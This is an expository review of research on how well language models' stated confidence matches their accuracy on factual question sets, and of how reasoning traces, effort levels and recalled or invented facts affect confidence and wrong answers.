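With that caveat, the rise in ECE from 0.042 to 0.702 has two parts. Replacing labelled bins with a bare number on TriviaQA adds 0.142. Moving from TriviaQA to SimpleQA, along with the other changes in procedure, adds 0.518. Question difficulty is probably the main reason the same model looks well calibrated in one paper and badly calibrated in the other.

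### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists have long known as the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 11 models, including V3 and R1, measuring overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy. Across all question sets, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, but all except the smallest were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

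Their simplest explanation is statistical. Difficulty lowers accuracy, but it lowers confidence only to the extent that the model detects it. If confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, overconfidence must grow. A model can therefore get a poor calibration score on SimpleQA without having a special flaw in how it handles obscure facts.

Michael and colleagues also designed a test that varies the difficulty of a question but keeps its form the same. The test gives a model a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model predicts their age at death and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables give the actual probability. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the actual probability was 9.6%.

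The researchers then fitted a line to overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls by as much as difficulty rises, and a slope near 1 means that confidence barely changes. The slope averaged 0.73 across six chat models and 0.17 across five reasoning models. It was 0.78 for V3 and only 0.05 for R1, although their predictions were about equally good.

Reasoning can evidently help a model adjust its confidence to difficulty, at least when the difficulty is visible in the question. A one-year range is clearly harder to hit than a twenty-year range, but a SimpleQA question gives fewer clues about whether a particular model has learned the answer. Between TriviaQA and SimpleQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's overconfidence rose by 52 points while its accuracy fell by 65, a slope of about 0.8. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but on factual recall this distilled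 model adjusted to difficulty about as weakly as the chat models did in the lifespan test.

### A constant 7%

Since R1-Distill-Qwen gets about 7% of SimpleQA right, it could achieve a nearly perfect ECE of 0.003 by stating 7% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, as with the constant confidence of 0.5 in the earlier worked example.

The Brier score showed the problem in that example, but it would not here, because any low number does well on both scores when nearly every answer is wrong. The constant 7% would have a Brier score of 0.068. The model's actual Brier score must be at least about 0.49, because the average of squared differences can't be smaller than the square of the average difference, which is 0.702 here.

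On TriviaQA, the same constant would be extremely underconfident, with an ECE of 0.65. To do well on both sets, a model must at least distinguish between the two kinds of question. Suppose it stated 72% for every TriviaQA question and 7% for every SimpleQA question. On each set, its ECE would be close to zero and its AUROC would be 0.5. But on an equal mixture of the two, its AUROC would be 0.84, simply because most of its right answers come from TriviaQA.

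AUROC therefore also depends on the choice of questions. This is consistent with the results for Qwen3-14B, whose confidence separates correct from incorrect answers much better on EntityQuestions, which mixes famous and obscure subjects, than on SimpleQA Verified.

### Questions that only one model answers

Harder questions raise both models' ECE, so difficulty explains why one model's scores differ so much between question sets, but not why a reasoning model should be worse calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart. When the models stated their confidence as bare numbers, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was within about 0.01 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, but 0.079 higher on SimpleQA. When the confidence format is roughly matched, the two studies hardly contradict each other.

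Part of the difference on SimpleQA comes from skipped questions, which do not count toward a model's ECE. In SimpleQA and FreshQA combined, Zeng and colleagues counted 2,492 skipped questions for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, about half of the total, but only 76 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 63 for Skywork-OR1. The main results therefore compare Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's ECE on only the questions it answered with the other two models' ECE on nearly all of them.

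Zeng and colleagues also report results for questions that both the instruction-tuned model and the reasoning models of the same size answered, and for questions that only the reasoning models answered. Both groups combine questions from SimpleQA and FreshQA.

| Model | Skipped | Shared: accuracy | Shared: ECE | Others: accuracy | Others: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 | – | – |
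| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 | 2.4% | 0.718 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 | 2.8% | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 | 3.7% | 0.717 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 | 3.2% | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 11.4% | 0.371 |

The instruction-tuned models mostly skipped hard questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 17.5% of the shared questions right, but only 3.7% of those that Qwen2.5-32B had skipped. R1-Distill's average stated confidence on the skipped questions was still about 75%, only 6 points lower than on the shared ones.

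At 32 billion parameters, the choice of questions explains a little under half of the distillation penalty. The distilled model's ECE over all the questions it attempted is about 0.68, roughly 0.09 higher than the instruction-tuned model's. On shared questions, the difference is 0.049. The two models are almost equally accurate on those questions, so the remaining difference comes from the distilled model's stated confidence, which is about 5 points higher. After reinforcement learning, the penalty almost disappears, and Skywork-OR1's ECE is only 0.009 higher than Qwen2.5-32B's.

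At 14 billion parameters, the penalty on shared questions is 0.094, the same as in the main SimpleQA results. About 0.07 of it comes from higher confidence and 0.02 from lower accuracy. DeepCoder's score is still 0.086 above the instruction-tuned model's. Distillation is therefore associated with greater overconfidence at both sizes, but the effect at 32 billion parameters is smaller than it appears in the main results.

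Restricting the comparison to shared questions is fair to the reasoning models, but it gives the instruction-tuned models no credit for skipping questions they can't answer. One could instead treat each skipped question as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which adds nothing to the calibration error. Qwen2.5-32B's ECE over both sets would then fall to about 0.3, less than half that of the distilled model. The shared-question figures are the ones needed to decide how far to trust an answer a model has already given, while the second calculation is more relevant to choosing a model for obscure questions.

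Zeng and colleagues suggest that small reasoning models skip few questions because they are less aware of what they don't know. They also tested whether the R1-Distill-Qwen models rarely skipped because they started from base models, which lack the general training that teaches a chat model to decline. Two other distilled models, which started from instruction-tuned models, skipped just as rarely. OpenThinker2-32B skipped 43 questions, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B skipped 78, compared with 1,107 for the instruction-tuned model of its size. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces therefore seems to remove the habit of declining that a model learned in earlier training.

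But a model that stops declining questions can still give lower confidence to answers that are likely to be wrong. A reasoning model may have more closely followed the prompt's instruction to give a "best guess". R1 skipped far fewer questions than V3, yet it was better calibrated.

### How much of R1's advantage is accuracy

The 19.1-point ECE gap between V3 and R1 on SimpleQA divides into accuracy and stated confidence in the same way as the gap between R1 and the distilled model, again assuming that both models are overconfident in every bin. R1's accuracy was 8.3 points higher, and its lower stated confidence accounts for the remaining 10.8 points, or 57% of the gap.

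The lack of a figure for accuracy on attempted questions matters more here than it did for the distilled model, because V3 may have skipped as many as 480 SimpleQA questions. If all the questions it skipped were from SimpleQA, its accuracy on the ones it attempted was 24.1%, not 21.4%. R1's accuracy on attempted questions could be as high as 30.3%. Depending on how many SimpleQA questions each model skipped, R1's higher accuracy explains between 5.6 and 8.9 points of the gap, and its lower confidence explains between 10.2 and 13.5.

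The shared questions give a cleaner estimate because accuracy and ECE cover the same answers. The two models' ECE differs by 17.9 points, of which 7.1 come from accuracy and 10.8 from confidence. By either method, R1's lower stated confidence accounts for more than half of its advantage, and perhaps as much as 70% on SimpleQA. R1 still averaged about 66% confidence on the shared questions but got about a third of them right.

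### Willingness to guess

Benchmarks of current models often measure how readily a model guesses, which can easily be mistaken for its stated confidence. A prominent example is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that not answering is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The current version has 3,000 open questions, which models answer without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

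The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. All these models reasoned at a high or maximum setting, so the figures can't show how reasoning affects the rate.

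A model with a low rate does not necessarily know more. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also lists a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Opus 5.5's net score of 48 implies that it answered about 65% correctly, more than either Gemini model, while also giving far more wrong answers than they did.

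The formula for the hallucination rate doesn't include stated confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model can have the worst possible rate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. It answers all of them, its stated confidence is 60% each time, and it gets 60 right. Its ECE is 0, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because it answered the other 40 incorrectly instead of declining any of them. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0% but gives the user no answers. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a model would have ranked fourth on their net score among the 36 models they tested.

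How often a model skips questions depends on its estimated chance of being right and on how high that chance must be before it answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and a skip scores zero, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Developers can change a model's threshold for answering through training, and users can change it through the prompt, without making its estimates more accurate.

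The two measures can differ widely for the models in the SimpleQA comparison. I applied the same formula to the skipped questions and accuracies that Zeng and colleagues report. The resulting rate is about 45% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 98% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although their stated confidence on shared questions differs by only about 5 points. R1's rate is also about 98%, but its stated confidence on SimpleQA was about 15 points lower than the distilled model's. These rates are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis, whose prompt discourages guessing.

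GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% therefore doesn't show whether it would overstate its confidence in those wrong answers. If it gave most of them a 20% chance of being right, it could guess often and still be well calibrated. Argon's 4% shows that it rarely gives a wrong answer when it could decline, but not whether it would state accurate confidence in the answers it does give.

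## Recalled and invented facts inside the reasoning trace

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's stated confidence fell far less than its accuracy from TriviaQA to SimpleQA. Its traces may be part of the reason. Remembering who received an award in 2010 takes no deduction, so a trace on such a question consists mostly of other facts, true or invented, about the award and its possible winners. Those facts can lead the model to the right answer, in which case it should be more confident, but they can also make a wrong answer look well supported.

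Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested whether reasoning helps models answer factual questions. They switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, using 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. They limited the EntityQuestions sample to questions about who made a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book and whom a person married, because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess.

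The researchers drew 100 answers per question and measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $n$ answers to a question are right, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all questions. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a high $k$ shows whether the model can produce the right answer at all. A model that gets a question right in 2 of 100 answers has a pass@1 of 2% on it but a pass@50 of 75%.

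Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the gain was often larger at high $k$. Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA Verified nearly doubled at some values of $k$. The weakest models had the largest relative gains, partly because a low score is easier to double. Some successes at high $k$ are probably lucky guesses, especially when the answer is a year, but scores also rose on the EntityQuestions items, whose answers are hard to guess.

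Breaking questions into steps does not seem to explain the gains. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact. Reasoning did not help more on the rest, although there were too few of them to compare precisely.

### Extra computation

A language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing a trace gives it more computation before it answers, whatever the words are. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less. On SimpleQA Verified, scores rose with more filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then fell.

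With its real traces, the model got 27.9% and 56.9% right on nearly the same questions. Meaningless filler therefore produced most of the gain in ordinary accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues consider the whole range of $k$ and attribute most of the benefit to the content of the traces.

One of their examples asks in what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not run. With filler of the same length, it also answered 2018. The one-year change could be luck, but the example shows that a trace can precede a better answer without containing any reason for it.

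When filler improves accuracy, it adds nothing to the text that the model can use when it states its confidence. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence depended heavily on the doubts and alternatives written in its traces. Gekhman and colleagues did not measure stated confidence, so how filler affects it remains unknown.

### Related facts as reminders

In real traces on these questions, the model lists candidate answers, recalls related facts or describes a search, but rarely derives the answer. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts make the answer easier for the model to recall, much as thinking of one concept helps a person recall related ones.

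To test this, they had a second model extract the facts from each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces. They removed anything the question already contained and any statement that gave away the answer. They then gave the list to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of its trace. Both versions clearly beat filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, using the list as the trace worked as well as full reasoning and used far fewer tokens.

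The list could still mention the right answer in another context, which might have worked as a hint. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

In another example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. When the researchers turned reasoning off and gave the model this list, it still answered correctly, even though they had removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. With filler, it named the seventh king. Listing the kings in order also helps the model count to ten, so this question needs slightly more than recall.

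### Invented facts and wrong answers

The model produces these reminders itself, so some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in 100 traces per question. They left out traces with no facts or with facts the checker could not judge. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one wrong fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

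Hard questions could produce both invented facts and wrong answers without one causing the other, so the researchers also compared flawed and clean traces within each question. They plotted accuracy after flawed traces against accuracy after clean ones and fitted a line. The slope would be 1 if flawed traces did as well as clean ones on every question. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

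The effect within a question therefore looks much smaller than the overall gap, and may be smaller still. Some questions had as few as ten traces of one kind, and random variation in the clean-trace accuracy pulls the slope below 1 even when there is no real difference. The researchers also told the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some true but obscure facts may count as invented. They checked only 20 of its verdicts by hand, and all 20 were right. They did not insert false facts into traces, so the audit links invented facts to wrong answers but doesn't prove that the invented facts cause the errors.

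A model should state lower confidence when its reasoning trace contains an invented fact. If it stated the same confidence after traces with and without invented facts on SimpleQA Verified, it would overstate its accuracy by 15 points more after the traces with them. Recalling only correct facts doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since a model can know several true things about a subject but not the one it needs. Almost 59% of the traces without invented facts on that set ended in a wrong answer.

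Gekhman and colleagues also estimated that keeping only traces whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A user with web search could look up the answer instead, so the result is mainly useful as a guide to training.

### Stored and unstored facts

Reminders can help only if the model learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study shares two authors with *Thinking to Recall* but uses different questions and many more models.

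To find out whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears. In the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, for example, the text stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The model had to complete the sentence or, in a second version, answer a question placed after the same text. It answered each version eight times without thinking. The grade for an item $q$ is the share of right answers among the $c_q$ right and $i_q$ wrong ones:

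$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

A fact counts as stored if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two versions. It counts as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions about it, which are asked without the Wikipedia text. Two of these ask for the bassist, given the band, and two ask for the band, given the bassist. The much stricter standard for knowing a fact widens the gap between stored and known facts.

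In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not known without thinking, and only about 5% to 20% of those not stored. The table gives these shares for eight models, calculated from the percentages that Calderon and colleagues report. The first two columns are shares of all facts.

| Model | Stored | Stored and known without thinking | Other stored facts recovered by thinking | Unstored facts recovered by thinking |
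|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 64% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 44% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 45% | 42% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 21% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 24% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 10% | 11% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 4% | 1% |

The large models had stored nearly all the facts, and most of their errors were failures of recall. Their figures for unstored facts are therefore based on few cases, about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the recovered facts may also have been stored already, since failing the Wikipedia test does not prove that a model lacks a fact.

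Thinking helped large models most with rare facts, those from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of these and 99.5% of popular facts, those from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. This is consistent with full-size reasoning models performing better on obscure questions. But the benchmark covers fairly prominent subjects, and no model is likely to have stored as large a share of the facts in SimpleQA.

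The Gemma models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, had stored fewer facts and recovered fewer of those they had stored. They were not trained to reason and did so only when prompted. In the three larger ones, prompted reasoning made it more likely that at least one of eight answers was right, but less likely that the model answered correctly with consistency. In most of the models trained to reason, thinking made right answers more consistent. Prompted reasoning also did not narrow the gap between rare and popular facts in the Gemma models. Calderon and colleagues did not test a distilled reasoning model, so such a model could have higher recovery rates than Gemma, but reasoning training can't help it remember a fact it never stored.

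Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (*HACK*, 2025) found a similar contrast in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a different method. They changed the models' internal activations in a direction meant to make answers more factual. This corrected up to 22% of errors on facts the models had shown they could recall, but less than 8% of errors on facts they lacked. The models could be highly certain in both cases, though certainty was measured from the probabilities they assigned, not from stated confidence.

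Most models in the study by Calderon and colleagues were worse at naming the band from the bassist than the bassist from the band, but this difference mostly disappeared when they could choose from four options. A trace that lists candidates may help in the same way, by letting the model recognise an answer it would struggle to recall, but only if the right answer is in the trace. This could be one reason why the alternatives in R1-Distill-Qwen's traces improved its discrimination on TriviaQA.

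### How far down the right answer lies

For obscure subjects, small models often rank the right answer too low for it to come up easily. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 500 confident errors each from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Both models answered without a reasoning trace. For each error, the researchers checked where the right answer's first token ranked among all possible first tokens.

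| Model | Question set | Median rank | In the top 5 | Below the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 46.1% | 8.3% |
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 42 | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 55.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 16 | 28.1% | 19.0% |

A model that considered a handful of alternatives would have a fair chance of finding the right answer on TriviaQA, but on PopQA it would often have to go through dozens, many of them meaningless word fragments.

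Huang and colleagues take the low ranks as a sign of gaps in the models' knowledge. The ranks alone can't prove this, because a stored fact may also rank low until the right context raises it. A rank of 42 is still near the top of Mistral's vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, but this may only mean that the model ranks names in general highly at that point. If the first token is a common first name, it may also rank high by chance, even if the model hasn't stored the fact.

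The paper's main claim is that training after pretraining multiplies confident errors. In one series of Llama-3.1-8B models tested on 22,267 questions, confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after instruction tuning, 621 after training on human preferences and 852 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. Confident correct answers also became more common, but the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 4% to 13%. The exact multiples deserve little weight because the counts differ between experiments. For Qwen3-8B, the increase from the base model is 35-fold in one table and tenfold in another.

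These results concern token probability, not stated confidence. Reinforcement learning lowered stated confidence in the distilled models that Zeng and colleagues tested. Huang and colleagues also found that hidden-state probes could partly separate confident errors from confident right answers in Mistral-7B, with an AUROC of about 0.8 in the later layers. A model's hidden states may therefore contain some information that its answer is wrong, even when the model ranks the right answer low.

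### Facts that only look like support

These findings suggest why compact reasoning models state high confidence on rare facts, though no experiment has tested this explanation directly. When such a model has not stored the answer, it can still recall or invent related material, and the trace then looks much like one that leads to a stored answer. If the model bases its stated confidence partly on the trace, it may state high confidence in both cases.

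To answer the SimpleQA question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, a small model might recall that Rosenblatt built an early neural network, that the award honours work in related fields, and that a certain researcher is famous for such work. These claims could all be true and make that researcher a plausible winner, but they would support a dozen other researchers equally well, so they should hardly raise the model's confidence in any one of them. The trace can't supply information that the model's weights lack, and a long trace may keep adding reasons for the first plausible name.

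Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. In Kale's analysis of wrong answers, those with invented facts had the highest stated confidence. In the audit by Gekhman and colleagues, a model much stronger than the distilled ones often gave a wrong answer even after stating only correct facts.

Other evidence limits how much this explanation can cover. Thinking lowered the stated confidence of every Qwen3 model on obscure Korean facts, so failing to recall a fact while thinking can also make a model less confident. Missing facts also don't cause all of a compact model's errors. Gemma 3 27B had stored more than half of the Wikipedia facts it could not recall without thinking. Only the 4-billion and 1-billion-parameter models had failed to store most of the facts they could not recall.

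### Stated confidence and knowledge of the fact

No study appears to have compared stated confidence on stored and unstored facts as Calderon and colleagues define them. The closest is *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which used 200 PopQA questions, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones. Eight models, some with thinking enabled, read a document with a false answer, reasoned about it and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For most of the models, Jeripity Venkata also knew whether the model had answered the question correctly before seeing any document.

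On the obscure questions, confidence was only slightly higher when the model had recalled the answer. The correlation was 0.134, so recall accounted for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. The models tended to give a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones, and adjusted little within either group. Ratings from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed the subject's fame more closely than whether the model had recalled the fact, while Claude's followed both about equally.

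If models behave similarly without a misleading document, this would help explain the SimpleQA results. A model that notices that a subject is obscure can lower its confidence on the whole set without being able to distinguish the obscure facts it knows from those it doesn't. Its AUROC would then stay low, as it did for all the smaller models that Zeng and colleagues tested. But the evidence is weak. The false document may have affected the ratings, and in one of the three conditions the models had to answer from the document alone, so those ratings reflected confidence in the document. The five-point scale is also coarse, and a model may have stored a fact even if it answered wrongly beforehand.

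Jeripity Venkata also describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off, recalled the same facts but gave opposite answers. The model was asked for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, an astronomer whom the false document called a politician. Under two different sets of instructions, it recalled that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It then accepted "politician" in one response, allowing that there might be another Seki, and rejected the document in the other. It rated its confidence 4 out of 5 both times.

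## What longer thinking does to confidence and to wrong answers

When a model has not stored the answer to a rare-fact question, a longer reasoning trace may only add facts that seem to support a wrong answer, which could make the model more confident in it. Several papers report this effect. However, Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models become better calibrated as a trace goes on. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "more thinking" can refer to three different comparisons.

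Researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with thinking off and with thinking on. They can also cut a single reasoning trace at different points and compare the confidence stated early and late. Or they can leave thinking on and compare low effort with high effort, using a setting or token budget that many developers provide.

The three comparisons can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right and is overconfident throughout. It states 90% confidence on average without a trace, 60% after a short trace at low effort, and 75% after a long trace at high effort. Turning thinking on at low effort improves its ECE from 0.40 to 0.10, but raising effort to high worsens it to 0.25. Cutting the long trace at successively later points could still show steady improvement if confidence starts near 90% and falls gradually to 75%.

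### Effort and confidence in wrong answers

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models answered questions from five datasets and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On the two easiest, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, every model got more than 90% right. StrategyQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were harder. On SimpleQA, the only dataset without answer options, every model got less than 40% right.

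Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that confidence this high occurred "particularly for incorrect responses". That phrase is not in the published abstract, and the models stated similar confidence when they were right.

As in other studies, calibration was worse on harder questions. Across the five sets, the correlation between Gemini's accuracy and its ECE was −1, the same as for a model that states the same high confidence on every set. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69, and Claude was the best calibrated of the four models overall.

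Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in o3-mini and Claude, the only models in their study that offered enough control over it. They conclude in the abstract that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but their average results are more mixed. Overall, higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. Both stayed about the same on StrategyQA, while on SimpleQA accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

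Higher effort seems to have raised stated confidence on both GPQA and SimpleQA, though ECE alone doesn't show this. On GPQA, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so average stated confidence rose by about 5 points if the figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout. On SimpleQA, confidence must have risen by more than ECE did. Calibration improved only on GPQA, where accuracy rose by more than confidence.

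Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. They report that it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between low and high effort.

The two figures therefore mean that o3-mini became about 7 points more confident in its wrong answers and Claude about 2 points. They don't measure how calibration changed over all questions. But the comparison counts the same questions at every effort level, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions the models got wrong.

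The same figure for right answers is missing. If o3-mini's confidence in those also rose by 7 points, higher effort raised its confidence in general but did not make it a worse guide to which answers were right. If it rose by more, discrimination may have improved. Mei and colleagues do not report AUROC, so their results don't show whether discrimination changed.

### A second pass over the trace

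A model can also use more computation by reviewing its finished trace. Mei and colleagues tried this with o3-mini, R1 and Claude on the three harder sets. In a new session, each model received the question, its earlier reasoning and its answer. It then stated how confident it was that the answer was right, but could not change it.

The researchers compared three prompts. One neutrally asked the model to think about the trace, another asked it to identify flaws, and the third asked it to identify flaws without showing it the confidence from the first pass.

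In one example, a model was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. It guessed 1961 from rough biographical dates and stated 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. On a second pass, it wrote that the answer rested on guesses about the artists' lives and lowered its confidence to 20%.

Averaged over the three models, the neutral prompt slightly raised ECE, while both prompts that asked for flaws lowered it, most of all on SimpleQA. But only R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated. Claude became worse calibrated, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. On a chemistry question that both o3-mini and Claude got wrong, o3-mini's confidence fell from 95% to 75% when it had to look for flaws, while Claude's rose from 90% to 95% with every prompt.

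R1's overconfidence may have risen when Zeng and colleagues asked for its confidence in a second message because that message did not include its reasoning trace. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, R1 did see its reasoning again and became better calibrated, which fits that explanation. But the neutral prompt also included the reasoning, and it raised the average ECE on SimpleQA, so asking for flaws in the reasoning may matter more than showing it.

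Asking the model for flaws in its answer may also lower its confidence in every answer, right or wrong. That would improve ECE on SimpleQA, where most answers are wrong, even if the model got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It could worsen ECE on StrategyQA, where most answers are right, and the prompt that hid the first confidence did slightly worsen it there. AUROC would show whether the second pass helps identify wrong answers.

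### Turning thinking on and turning it up

Wrong answers can become more common even if a model's accuracy stays the same, because the model may answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, measured this in 14 reasoning models that had no access to search. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA; 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly want to know; and all 824 from FRAMES, which often requires combining several facts.

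Zhao and colleagues did not ask the models to state their confidence, but told most of them to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". For those models, the decision to answer is a crude sign of confidence. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions with this instruction, so their prompts left it out.

Their "hallucination ratio" is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate differently, so the figures below are called shares of wrong answers.

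Six of the models could also run with little or no thinking. The table compares their SimpleQA results in that setting with their results at a low level of thinking, and each cell lists the two in that order. The last two columns can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% / 41.4% | 24.5% / 14.9% | 55% / 44% | 45% / 74% |
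| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% / 22.1% | 82.4% / 40.6% | 3% / 37% | 15% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% / 22.4% | 29.1% / 48.1% | 58% / 30% | 30% / 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% / 25.9% | 37.5% / 46.3% | 40% / 28% | 38% / 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% / 3.3% | 77.1% / 30.0% | 19% / 67% | 5% / 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% / 3.4% | 48.6% / 33.1% | 47% / 64% | 8% / 9% |

With thinking on, four of the six models gave fewer wrong answers, and every model except Claude was more likely to be right when it attempted an answer. GPT-5 improved most clearly, answering more questions and making fewer mistakes. The two Qwen3 models gave no more correct answers with thinking, but they declined to answer far more often.

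Beyond this point, more effort mostly raised the share of wrong answers. From low to high effort, GPT-5's share on SimpleQA rose by 9 percentage points, almost back to its level without thinking, although it still got about twice as many questions right as it did without thinking. The share rose by 12 points for o3-mini, by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Accuracy barely changed in most models. For example, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens but got about the same number of questions right.

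GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave fewer wrong answers when the researchers turned thinking on, but more when they increased the amount of thinking. A study that tests only one of these changes can show that thinking reduces wrong answers or that it increases them, depending on which change it tests.

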